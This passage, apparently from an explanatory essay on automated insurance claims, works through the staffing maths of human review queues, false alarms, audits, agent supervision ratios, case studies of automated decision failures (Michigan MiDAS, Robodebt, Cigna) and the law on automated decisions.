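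The economic case for passing hard problems upward comes from Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*. It is costly to match each problem with somebody who knows how to solve it. Production workers therefore learn to deal with the most common or easiest problems, and specialists take the harder ones. How far a specialist's time stretches depends on how much the workers cannot solve. If an exception takes 30 minutes, a handler with six productive hours settles 12 a day:

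claims one handler can cover = 12 ÷ share of claims that become exceptions

She covers 240 claims a day at an exception rate of 5 percent, 120 at 10 percent, and 48 at 25 percent.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, surveyed work based on this model and reported that early empirical studies had confirmed many of its main implications. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI agents to the model. Agents that know about as much as the workers take over routine work and shift people toward solving exceptions, which is roughly what the insurer plans. If the agents know as much as the specialists, they instead shift people from problem-solving into routine work. Total output is higher when the AI can work alone than when it can only advise, but the gains then go mainly to the most knowledgeable people.

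The model assumes that knowledge is nested, so that anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. *The Turing Valley* (2024), by the same two economists, drops this assumption. People and AI then have different knowledge, neither ranks above the other, and together they may solve problems that neither could solve alone. This seems closer to a claims department. A program may apply a 60-page policy more reliably than any handler and still misinterpret an email that a trainee would understand. Cases that are difficult for the program go to the queue, even though a handler may find them trivial.

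The model also relies on workers noticing when they are stuck, which language models do unreliably. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists frequent misstatement of confidence among the ways these models fail.

### How a claim moves through the queue

Suppose the claim for the car door arrives without page two of the policy. It passes through five steps:

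1. *Trigger.* The program stops the claim, either because a rule says that an incomplete policy needs a person or because its own estimate of the risk of error exceeds a threshold.
2. *Routing.* The program sends the claim to somebody who can settle it. Any handler can find a missing page, so the claim should not go to the one handler who investigates fraud.
3. *Priority.* The claim takes its place among the others that are waiting.
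4. *Decision.* The handler finds the page and pays $900. She also records why the program stopped and whether its own answer would have been right.
5. *Feedback.* A manager goes through these records and changes the rules.

Serving claims in order of arrival is simple but can be expensive. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models AI agents that compete for one person's answers. If every answer takes the same time and the agents have no other work while they wait, the person should answer the most important question first. This is a special case of Smith's rule (1956), which divides the cost of a day's delay by the time the case takes and puts the highest result first. Say one claim costs $40 a day in car rental and takes 60 minutes to settle, while another costs $30 a day and takes 15 minutes. The results are $0.67 and $2 per minute of handling time, so the second claim goes first. Slow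 claims with a low cost of delay might never reach the front under this rule, so the insurer also needs to set a maximum age at which a claim goes first.

In the same model, an agent can keep searching after it asks a question, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The claims program could likewise keep looking for page two while the claim waits.

The feedback step is easy to neglect because the queue still runs without it. If one scanning fault causes 12 exceptions a day, handlers spend six hours a day on them until somebody repairs the scanner.

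### Why five handlers are only just enough

With 10 percent exceptions, the staffing works out as follows:

- 500 claims × 10 percent = 50 exceptions a day
- 50 exceptions × 30 minutes = 25 hours of work
- 5 handlers × 6 hours = 30 hours available
- 25 ÷ 30 = 83 percent busy

Four handlers would have 24 hours and fall two claims further behind every day. Five have five hours to spare, which may look like waste, but exceptions do not arrive at even intervals. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, applies a standard formula from queueing theory to this problem:

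average wait = probability of having to wait ÷ (claims the handlers can settle per hour − claims arriving per hour)

As arrivals approach capacity, the number in brackets approaches zero and the wait becomes very long. The table applies the formula to the five handlers, assuming that exceptions arrive at random and that handling times vary widely around 30 minutes.

| Exceptions a day | Exception rate | How busy the handlers are | Average wait |
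|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 percent | 67 percent | 6 minutes |
| 50 | 10 percent | 83 percent | 22 minutes |
| 55 | 11 percent | 92 percent | 58 minutes |
| 58 | 11.6 percent | 97 percent | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| 60 or more | 12 percent or more | 100 percent | Grows without limit |

Five more exceptions a day, or one percent of all claims, more than double the wait. *SARC* concludes that nobody can set the rule for escalating cases independently of staffing. A compliance manager who asks for a person to review "a few more" claims is committing handlers' hours, whether or not she has a budget for them.

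Suppose a hailstorm raises the exception rate to 25 percent. The program passes on 125 claims a day, the handlers settle 60, and the other 65 join the backlog. After ten working days, 650 claims are waiting. By Little's law, the wait is the backlog divided by the number of claims settled per day, or about 11 working days. When the exception rate returns to 10 percent, the handlers can settle only ten more claims a day than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes 65 working days, or about three months.

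The insurer could cap the hours of review it demands of its handlers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes such a cap for institutions that review AI output, acknowledges that a cap limits reviewers' load but does not by itself stop the backlog from growing. *SARC* would have an overloaded system add operators, escalate fewer cases, or block the action. Blocking is a safe default when an AI agent is about to delete a database, but less so when it means that a family whose house has burned down goes unpaid because nobody has time to read their claim.

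Escalating fewer cases means paying more claims without review. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derived mathematically when this is sensible. A case should go to a person if the expected cost of the program's error exceeds the cost of review plus the cost of delaying the cases behind it. Review takes thirty minutes of a handler's time, which costs the insurer $25. A claim with a 10 percent chance of a $400 error has an expected cost of $40, so it should be reviewed when the queue is empty. If the queue is long and reviewing the claim would cause $20 worth of delay, the total cost of review is $45 and the program should pay the claim. The threshold for escalation therefore rises with the backlog.

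But the threshold should fall when the program becomes less reliable, for instance because it has never processed hail damage. If the chance of error on the same claim doubles, the expected cost is $80 and review is worthwhile even with the long queue. The program's score may still be 10 percent, because it reflects past reliability. Wang and Rachev point out that demand for reviewers rises when the algorithm gets worse, and that beyond a certain combination of volume and unreliability, no policy can maintain safety standards without an endlessly growing queue. Their results come from a model and were not tested in a real department, but the hailstorm shows how easily an insurer could reach that point.

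### False alarms and missed errors

The figures so far show how many claims the handlers can review, but not whether these are the claims with mistakes. Suppose the program gets 2 percent of its decisions wrong, or ten a day, and its flags catch 70 percent of those errors.

| | Flagged | Passed without review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's answer is wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Program's answer is right | 43 | 447 | 490 |
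| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Only seven of the 50 exceptions are real errors, so 86 percent of the flags are false alarms. But the program flags only 43 of the 490 sound claims, or 9 percent, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 9 percent. The insurer should ask whether an advertised rate is a percentage of the flagged claims or of the sound claims.

Reviewing the queue gets duller as the program improves, because a larger share of the flags are false alarms. If the error rate halves to 1 percent and the flags work as before, handlers see three or four real errors a day among about 47 exceptions, so about 93 percent of the flags are false alarms. Some of these still need a person. For example, a handler has to find a missing page even if the program would have guessed the right amount.

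Hospitals have measured the problem at a much larger scale. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. About 382,000 of these were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they examined, 88.8 percent were false. That proportion is close to the insurer's, but the effect on staff may differ because a nurse has seconds to judge an alarm, while a claims handler has half an hour.

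Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers scrutinize repeated requests less and less until review becomes reflexive, and warn that this may be well under way before any failure gets through. If the insurer's handlers miss two of the seven flagged errors, five wrong decisions a day reach policyholders, and the department catches half of the program's errors instead of 70 percent.

### Auditing the claims that passed

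The three errors a day that the program never flags add up to 750 a year. They do not affect the length of the queue, the handlers' speed or the override rate. Some policyholders will complain if they receive too little, but few will report receiving too much.

The insurer can audit a random sample of the 450 claims that pass each day to look for these errors. A daily sample of 20 contains 20 × 3 ÷ 450 = 0.13 errors on average, so the auditors find one about every seven or eight working days. In a month of 20 working days they check 400 claims and find between two and three errors on average, but they have about a 7 percent chance of finding none. A month with no errors found is weak evidence that the error rate is low, because it is still compatible with a rate of about 0.75 percent, which is slightly worse than the actual rate.

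At 20 minutes each, the audits take 6.7 hours a day, more than the five handlers have to spare. A sixth handler costs $75,000 a year, which reduces the saving from choosing level 7 over level 4 from $525,000 to $450,000. The six handlers would be busy 88 percent of the time, but exceptions need not wait longer, because audits can be left for a quiet hour. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the general point that checking is still necessary when supervision is reduced. Somebody still has to define the system's authority beforehand, preserve evidence while it runs, validate the results and deal with disputes. An insurer that counts only the exceptions will underestimate this work.

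Auditing is better justified as protection against sudden faults than as a way to correct individual mistakes. The sixth handler finds about 33 errors a year for $75,000, or about $2,250 each, while an error on a car door costs a few hundred dollars. But if a bad update makes 20 percent of the passed claims wrong, a sample of 20 has about a 99 percent chance of containing at least one wrong claim on the first day (1 − 0.8^20). To recognize the error, the auditors need the original documents and an outside source of prices.

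An insurer that cares most about expensive mistakes can check more of its large payments, but it should keep those results separate from the random sample. Combining them would give an error rate that is accurate for neither the large payments nor the department as a whole.

### How many agents one person can supervise

A single claims program sends its exceptions to a shared queue. Some firms instead run many AI agents, each working through a case over an hour or more and occasionally needing a person. Roboticists have a measure for this, called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined it as an estimate of how many robots one user can operate effectively at once:

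fan-out = time a robot can run alone ÷ time it needs attention + 1

Suppose an agent at the insurer works alone for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of a handler's time. The agent takes up one-twelfth of her time, so she can supervise 12 such agents (55 ÷ 5 + 1).

The formula assumes that each interaction still takes five minutes however many agents the handler has. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, doubted this after experiments with simulated robots. They divided the time for an interaction into four parts: checking all the robots to choose one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Checking takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ more. If each additional agent adds 30 seconds to every interaction, the handler can supervise seven agents instead of 12.

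They had also overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone. Users saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it before it got stuck, or gave it short tasks because they didn't trust it with long ones.

Later work disagrees about whether fan-out overestimates or underestimates how many robots one person can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found, with mathematics and simulations, that one person can always manage at least as many robots as fan-out predicts, depending on how the work is scheduled and how much the times vary. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) reports a study in which the two most common models overestimated the number. It treats the robots' ability as an upper limit that people fall further below the more they misjudge what the robots can do. The two results may be compatible, because a simulated operator can follow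 a good schedule without ever misjudging a robot. The 2025 study is the safer guide for staffing a department.

The largest published ratio among these sources comes from driverless cars. According to Waymo's *Advice Not Control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is 43 vehicles per person, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. Waymo also provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour that an assistant is on duty. An insurer should be careful about copying this ratio, because it depends on how often the cars need help. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked Waymo and six other operators how often that happens, and then complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" across the industry about its use of remote assistants.

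Evidence from offices is thinner still. Reid and colleagues note that data on the failures of AI agents remain scarce because companies have reputational reasons not to publish them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that firms will move toward a few highly expert people, each steering a large fleet of agents, and that the capacity to verify work will be the main constraint. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is more cautious and calls it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Fan-out measures only how many agents a person can keep working, and it includes agents that repeatedly pay the wrong amount without signaling a problem, so it cannot answer this question.

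Fan-out is also an average. If all 12 agents lose access to the same price list at once and each needs five minutes of attention, the last one waits 55 minutes. The error from overestimating fan-out grows with the size of the organization. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models firms in which a person or an AI can fill any post, and calculates the number of posts at each level by multiplying the spans of control above it. If a manager has five handlers and assumes each can supervise 12 agents, she will put 60 agents under them. If each can supervise only seven, they can cover 35, and the other 25 work with less supervision than she planned.

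### Signs that a queue is in trouble

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer. They also recommend tracking the age of waiting cases, approvals per hour, time per case, and the rates of escalation, override and detection of planted errors. Most of these measures can rise or fall for good reasons as well as bad ones.

| Sign | It may be harmless if | It may be serious if |
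|---|---|---|
| The oldest cases keep getting older | A few claims are waiting for a court | Handlers take the easy claims and leave the hard ones |
| Review time per case falls | Handlers have better tools | Handlers have stopped reading the files |
| The exception rate falls | The program has improved | Somebody has loosened the threshold |
| The override rate falls | The program has improved | Handlers accept whatever it proposes |

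Congestion alone can reduce checking. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, longer checks on AI drafts make other work wait, so a reviewer checks only drafts whose risk exceeds a threshold. This threshold rises with congestion.

The signs can also mask one another. During the hailstorm, the backlog grows by 65 claims a day. If handlers cut their review time from 30 to 20 minutes, they settle 90 claims a day instead of 60, and the backlog grows by only 35. If a manager also loosens the threshold so that the program flags 90 claims a day instead of 125, the backlog stops growing. The age of the cases levels off and the department appears to have recovered, but each flagged claim gets two-thirds of the review time it used to, and 35 claims a day that the program would previously have flagged go out unread when the program is probably at its least reliable.

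Loosening a threshold can be the right choice, as Wang and Rachev's calculation shows, but somebody should make that choice openly. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that raises its permitted error rate until the number of cases for review fits the reviewers' capacity. The insurer could apply the same principle without the statistical method. Whoever changes the threshold would record the old and new values, the reason, an estimate of the extra errors and a date for changing it back. While the looser threshold applies, auditors would draw part of their sample from claims the old one would have stopped.

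## Decisions completed without a person: straight-through processing and automatic adjudication

Auditors read 20 claims a day, but the insurer's program settles another 430 that nobody reads. In straight-through processing, a case goes from arrival to completion without any person handling it. Securities markets, banks and tax offices have worked this way for decades. Automatic adjudication is the part of straight-through processing in which a program decides what somebody is entitled to or owes, such as an insurance payment or a traffic fine.

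### How most cases came to need nobody

When a pension fund buys shares through a broker, the fund and the broker each record the security, quantity, price and accounts involved. Clerks once compared these records by hand, but a program can do it if both firms use the same code for the security and the same message format. If the records match, the shares and money change hands, and people deal only with the mismatches.

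Payments, tax assessment and small insurance claims depend on the same five elements.

| | Share trade | Bank payment | Tax return | Small car claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | Codes for the security and the accounts | Account numbers with check digits | Employers' and banks' reports in fixed formats | Policy number and coded repair bill |
| Fixed rule | Both sides' records must match | The account must exist and hold the money | Tax follows from reported income | Pay if the policy covers the damage |
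| Tolerance | A small difference in the amount | Usually none | A small gap between return and reports | A bill slightly above the price list |
| Reconciliation (comparing separate records afterwards) | The firm's holdings against the depository's | The bank's ledger against the clearing system's | The return against later reports | Payments against the bank statement |
| Appeal | Dispute with the other firm | Request to recall the payment | Formal objection | Complaint to a handler |

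The tolerance largely determines how many cases stop for review. If the price list gives $890 for the car door and the bill is $900, a review that costs $25 to recover $10 loses money. A 3 percent tolerance lets the bill through without one. But if every garage learned the figure and added 3 percent to its bills, the insurer's 450 automatic claims a day, averaging $1,000 each, would cost it $13,500 more a day, or nearly $3.4 million a year. Every bill would still pass, and only someone who compared average prices over time would notice the increase.

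The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which runs the central systems for settling US securities trades, publishes a figure close to a rate of untouched cases. It is the share of trades that investors or their agents affirm, meaning they agree that the details are right, by 9 p.m. on the day of the trade. The share was 69 percent in December 2023, when DTCC (2024) urged firms to automate and aim for 90 percent. DTCC reported 94.55 percent on May 29, 2024, one day after American markets moved to settling trades on the next business day, and *Equities by the Numbers* (DTCC, 2026) gives 94.80 percent for April 2026. Trades that miss the 9 p.m. cutoff cost more to process, as Markets Media noted, and the deadline and this extra cost probably did as much as software to raise the rate.

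Affirmation is only a stand-in for straight-through processing, because a clerk can affirm a trade by hand. What DTCC labels auto-affirmation makes up 11 percent of eligible volume, and the figures do not show how much work people did on the rest. Earlier agreement also did not bring fewer failures, as the share of deliveries that failed at DTCC's two main US clearing and settlement units rose slightly between May 2024 and April 2026, from 2.00 to 2.14 percent at one and from 2.83 to 3.01 percent at the other. Firms also had a day less to fix mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show that automation made anything worse.

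### What the straight-through processing rate conceals

The straight-through processing rate is the share of cases completed without any person touching them:

straight-through processing rate = cases completed untouched ÷ all cases received

At the insurer this is 450 ÷ 500, or 90 percent. Suppose the 450 automatic claims average $1,000 and the 50 exceptions average $20,000. The automatic claims are worth $450,000 a day and the exceptions $1 million, so 90 percent of the cases account for 31 percent of the money. The five handlers control more than twice as much money as the program, but a director who hears "90 percent automated" may think the program controls most of what the insurer pays out.

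If the insurer weights claims by value, it should use the amount claimed. Weighting by the amount paid gives a refused claim no weight, however large it was.

The rate also depends on what the insurer counts. If 20 of the 450 policyholders write in afterwards and a handler reopens their claims, the program has completed only 430, or 86 percent. If the insurer leaves paper claims out of the total because the program can't read them, the rate goes up even though the program does the same work. A wrong decision also counts as completed, so the three undetected errors a day in the earlier example raise the rate as much as three correct payments would.

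Payments and refusals should have separate automation rates. If 20 of the 450 automatic decisions are refusals, then 5,000 people a year get a refusal that nobody at the insurer has considered, and the combined figure of 90 percent doesn't distinguish them from the people who were paid.

### From street-level officials to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines what happens to official judgment when an agency automates thousands of cases. It starts from political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over what they get. The paper traces two Dutch systems through three stages.

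Officials who awarded student grants originally knew many of the students and judged each case. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anybody who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials also decided that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step required the agency to standardize the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. When students began to enter their own data, the clerks started to disappear, leaving a system-level bureaucracy of designers,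 managers and help-desk staff.

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each take the circumstances into account. Afterwards a camera photographed the license plate and a central agency's computer sent a fixed fine. A driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing could no longer get the fine reduced. At first the agency did not print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

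Bovens and Zouridis thought that discretion had moved to the people who turn legal text into code, because they choose what vague terms mean. In the student grant system, designers had interpreted the rule on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. A designer's odd reading affects everybody, not just the people who come to one official's desk.

The insurer's rule-writer is in the same position. She might have to decide whether "sudden damage" includes a dent that the policyholder noticed a week later. The 28 handlers would have given different answers, and each handler's answer would probably have varied from day to day. If the question comes up in 2 percent of automatic claims, her one answer applies to 2,250 claims a year.

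Fully automating decisions has considerable advantages. A computer can't be swayed by the sight of a student's car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson that found much better legal quality where expert systems fully supported decisions. Most of the errors in that research occurred where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggested that the halfway stage, in which an official accepts proposals on a screen, may be the worst of the three. Their evidence comes from two agencies in one country, both applying if-then rules to large numbers of similar cases, and they did not extend the argument to teaching, nursing or most policing.

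They worried that the last stage would be too rigid, since a rule applied without exception can be arbitrary if it ignores relevant facts. They proposed hardship clauses, customer panels, outside review of the software and public access to its decision trees.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), described how it worked:

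1. The program compared employers' wage reports with what claimants had reported, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent each flagged claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. It found fraud if the claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It also found fraud if she ticked certain answers, even if she added that she had not meant to mislead anyone.
4. It demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount.
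5. If she did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, it intercepted her tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of her wages.

Fraud requires intent, which the program had no way to determine. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014. A year later, the agency demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380 because she had not replied. She said she never saw the questionnaire, though she admitted to deleting some of the agency's emails.

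The data were also poor. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency often spread them evenly over the weeks. A waiter who earned $5,200 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost his job would appear to have earned $400 every week, including the weeks he truthfully claimed benefits. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72 percent of the 6,872 findings it had reversed by May 2017 to this averaging. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained also pointed to a fault in importing data into the $47 million system, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

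That 93 percent, the best-known number in the case, comes from a first, partial review of 22,427 cases, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. The final review covered 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings of fraud reversed |
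|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |

That makes about 44,000 reversals in total. The agency said that most of these people had received too much, but without intending fraud. The program therefore often detected real overpayments but wrongly penalized the people who received them.

The second row suggests that adding a person would not have solved the problem. Staff who made findings used the same decision trees as the program, so a claimant who didn't answer was found guilty either way. The lower reversal rate may mean that investigators caught some errors, or that they received different cases. CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended a different process, in which examiners would review the program's proposals. They would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with a proposal.

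Few people appealed. The agency counted 4,955 cases resolved on appeal in addition to the 62,784, or about 7 percent of the combined total. Many claimants learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal. The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 and later set out to refund more than $20.8 million. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The Michigan Attorney General announced in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) that a separate $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024.

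### Robodebt

Australia's Income Compliance Program, now commonly called Robodebt, began as a pilot in early 2015 and looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, acknowledges that when a recipient's reported income differed from the tax office's figures and nobody had explained the difference, it calculated some debts from tax data averaged over a whole year.

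Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in half a year of work and received benefits in the other half. Averaging spreads her earnings across the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. She correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, but she now appears to have hidden A$13,000. Anyone with seasonal or irregular work was exposed to this error, and such people are common among those who claim benefits for part of a year.

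The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to the parliamentary report *Accountability and justice*. Community Legal Centres Australia reports in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that some recipients could not respond to the letters because of disability or distress.

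Some people did appeal and win. The legal centres point to numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging, but each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the scheme kept producing others until November 2019. The government later settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials. It also recommended a clear path to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and access to business rules and algorithms for independent experts. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed much the same in 2002. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since the Commission's report protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes.

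An insurer can apply the first recommendation with little effort by recording which rule produced each decision it reverses after a complaint. Five successful complaints about different rules probably reflect ordinary mistakes, but five about the same rule are a reason to suspend it and look for everyone else it affected.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx checked each request against the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches, without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said that 50 denials took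 ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials take 100 hours in all. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, and a doctor had technically reviewed each of these. The denials would even lower Cigna's straight-through processing rate, because that rate excludes any case a person handled, even with a single click.

Cigna replied that the process pays providers quickly and leaves medical directors time for more complex reviews, and that a denial should not lead to extra costs for patients who use in-network providers. A ProPublica reporter told the public broadcaster OPB that the system does approve matching claims automatically, but that the investigation was about the batch it denies. The Hospitalist reported that patients have also sued in California, alleging that Cigna failed to give their claims the "thorough, fair, and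 objective" review that state rules require. The 1.2-second figure comes from internal documents that journalists obtained.

The items on the list typically cost a few hundred dollars, and former employees said the company knew many patients would pay rather than appeal, according to Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023). ProPublica reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of a House committee, wrote to Cigna that about 80 percent of one group of its refusals to approve care before treatment were overturned. That figure didn't cover PxDx denials, so she could only ask whether they would be overturned as often.

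### When nobody objects

An easy test for the ten-level scale was to ask what happens if the handler does nothing. In these cases, the consequences of inaction by the person receiving the decision mattered more.

| | Securities settlement | Michigan | Robodebt | Cigna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Two firms' separate records of one trade | Quarterly wages spread over weeks | Yearly income spread over fortnights | Diagnosis and treatment codes, without the patient's file |
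| If the affected party does nothing | The trade stays unaffirmed and costs more | A finding of fraud | A debt from averaged income | The denial stands |
| Who bears an error | Either firm | The claimant | The recipient | The patient or provider |
| Use of appeals | Routine contact between professionals | About 7 percent of cases | Successful appeals left the rule in place | Many patients paid instead |

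Securities firms have good data partly because each of them loses money when the data is bad. An error can hurt either side of a trade, and both sides keep their own records and employ people to dispute errors. Michigan's claimants often had no records with which to dispute the agency's, and the agency did not pay for its mistakes until years later.

Whether a decision can be reversed depends on time as well as on law. An insurer that overpays a garage by $100 can deduct the excess from the next bill. But if the state takes someone's wages and refunds them several years later, the refund doesn't undo a missed rent payment or a bankruptcy.

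A low appeal rate can mean that the decisions are good or that appealing is too much trouble, and the organization may profit when people don't bother to appeal. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses $300 claims, 7 percent of the policyholders appeal, and all who appeal win. The insurer keeps an average of $279 per wrongly refused claim. Its accounts will draw attention only to wrong payments, because those are the errors that lose it money.

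For the claims department, the simplest safeguard is to let the program pay claims by itself but send the 20 it would refuse each day to handlers. At the full 20 minutes each, these would take just over one person's time, or about $83,000 a year. If that is too expensive, the insurer could call a random sample of refused policyholders, including those who never complained, and recheck their claims with them.

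### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers how people oversee a system. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the outcome.

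European data protection authorities have partly closed the loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave for firms that have a person click to approve each decision. Under their guidelines, token approval does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if the insurer bought fraud scores from a vendor and its handlers refused nearly every claim above a certain score, the score might count as the decision.

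The United Kingdom has loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organizations make significant decisions automatically on most lawful grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, so a person's signature alone should not exempt a decision from the rules. Much of this protection helps only people who object, and in Michigan people objected in about one case in 14.

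American rules on insurance denials come mainly from the states and mostly concern health insurance. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed health professional, not an AI tool, to make any denial based on medical necessity. Texas has barred the firms that review treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make such denials, even in part, since September 2025. Since January 2026, Nebraska has not allowed AI to be the sole basis for such a denial. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, is the most relevant to the Cigna case because it requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

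None of these four laws covers car or home insurance. The nearest equivalent there is a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted in December 2023 and about half the states have taken up. Under the bulletin, insurers are expected to keep a written program for governing their use of AI. An insurer that wanted to meet Arizona's standard voluntarily could check its compliance with the timestamps it already needs for finding the effective level, since a handler who refused 50 claims in ten seconds did not review them individually.

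## Designing the jobs that remain for people

An insurer that wants independent judgment on every refusal has to create a job in which somebody can exercise it. But firms often create the remaining jobs by default, automating whatever they can and leaving the rest to people. Researchers call this the leftover principle.

### Three ways to divide the work

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel and his co-authors described the leftover principle and two competing principles. Hirose (2020) attributes all three to them and examines a case of each in *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method*.

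Under the leftover principle, people receive the tasks that are too rare or too cheap to be worth automating and those that are too irregular for a designer to specify. At the insurer, one handler might spend the morning retyping handwritten bills and the afternoon on a suspected arson. Parasuraman and colleagues objected that automating each part of a system wherever it saves money does not usually produce the best overall system.

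The compensatory principle, the idea behind the Fitts list, assigns people and machines the work that each does best. It fixes their roles in advance, but circumstances may change. Hirose gives the example of an American Airlines crew that accepted a late change of runway near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The shorter approach left the pilots little time to reprogram the flight computer. One typed "R" for a waypoint called Rozo, and the computer selected a different one, Romeo. The aircraft crashed. Entering the route was a reasonable job for a pilot with time to check it, but this crew did not have enough time.

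The complementarity or congruence principle starts from how people and machines act together. It aims to preserve people's understanding of the process over the long term, so that they can stay in control when conditions change. *Human-machine function allocation* (Bye et al., 1999) gives the criterion of allocating functions to maximize operators' understanding of the situation and their ability to handle unexpected events. By that criterion, a claims handler might keep all of a difficult claim even though the program could do two-thirds of it. The insurer would give up some savings, and it has no simple way to measure the understanding it gets in return.

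*Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) argues that such choices concern everyone who commissions, designs or uses a work system. The manager who buys the claims program shapes the remaining jobs whether or not she thinks about them. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) trace a related fault in their own discipline to the habit of treating people as components of a system.

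### Bainbridge's argument, tried on an office

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, worked out where the leftover principle leads in process plants and cockpits:

1. Designers consider operators unreliable and try to eliminate them.
2. They still leave operators the tasks that they cannot think how to automate.
3. Operators must therefore take over when the automation fails, using skills that they no longer practice.
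4. Until then they must monitor a machine that the owners installed because it does the job better than they do.

Bainbridge also noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. An operator may have only seconds to respond, whereas a claim can usually wait a few hours. Parts of Bainbridge's argument may therefore not apply to office work.

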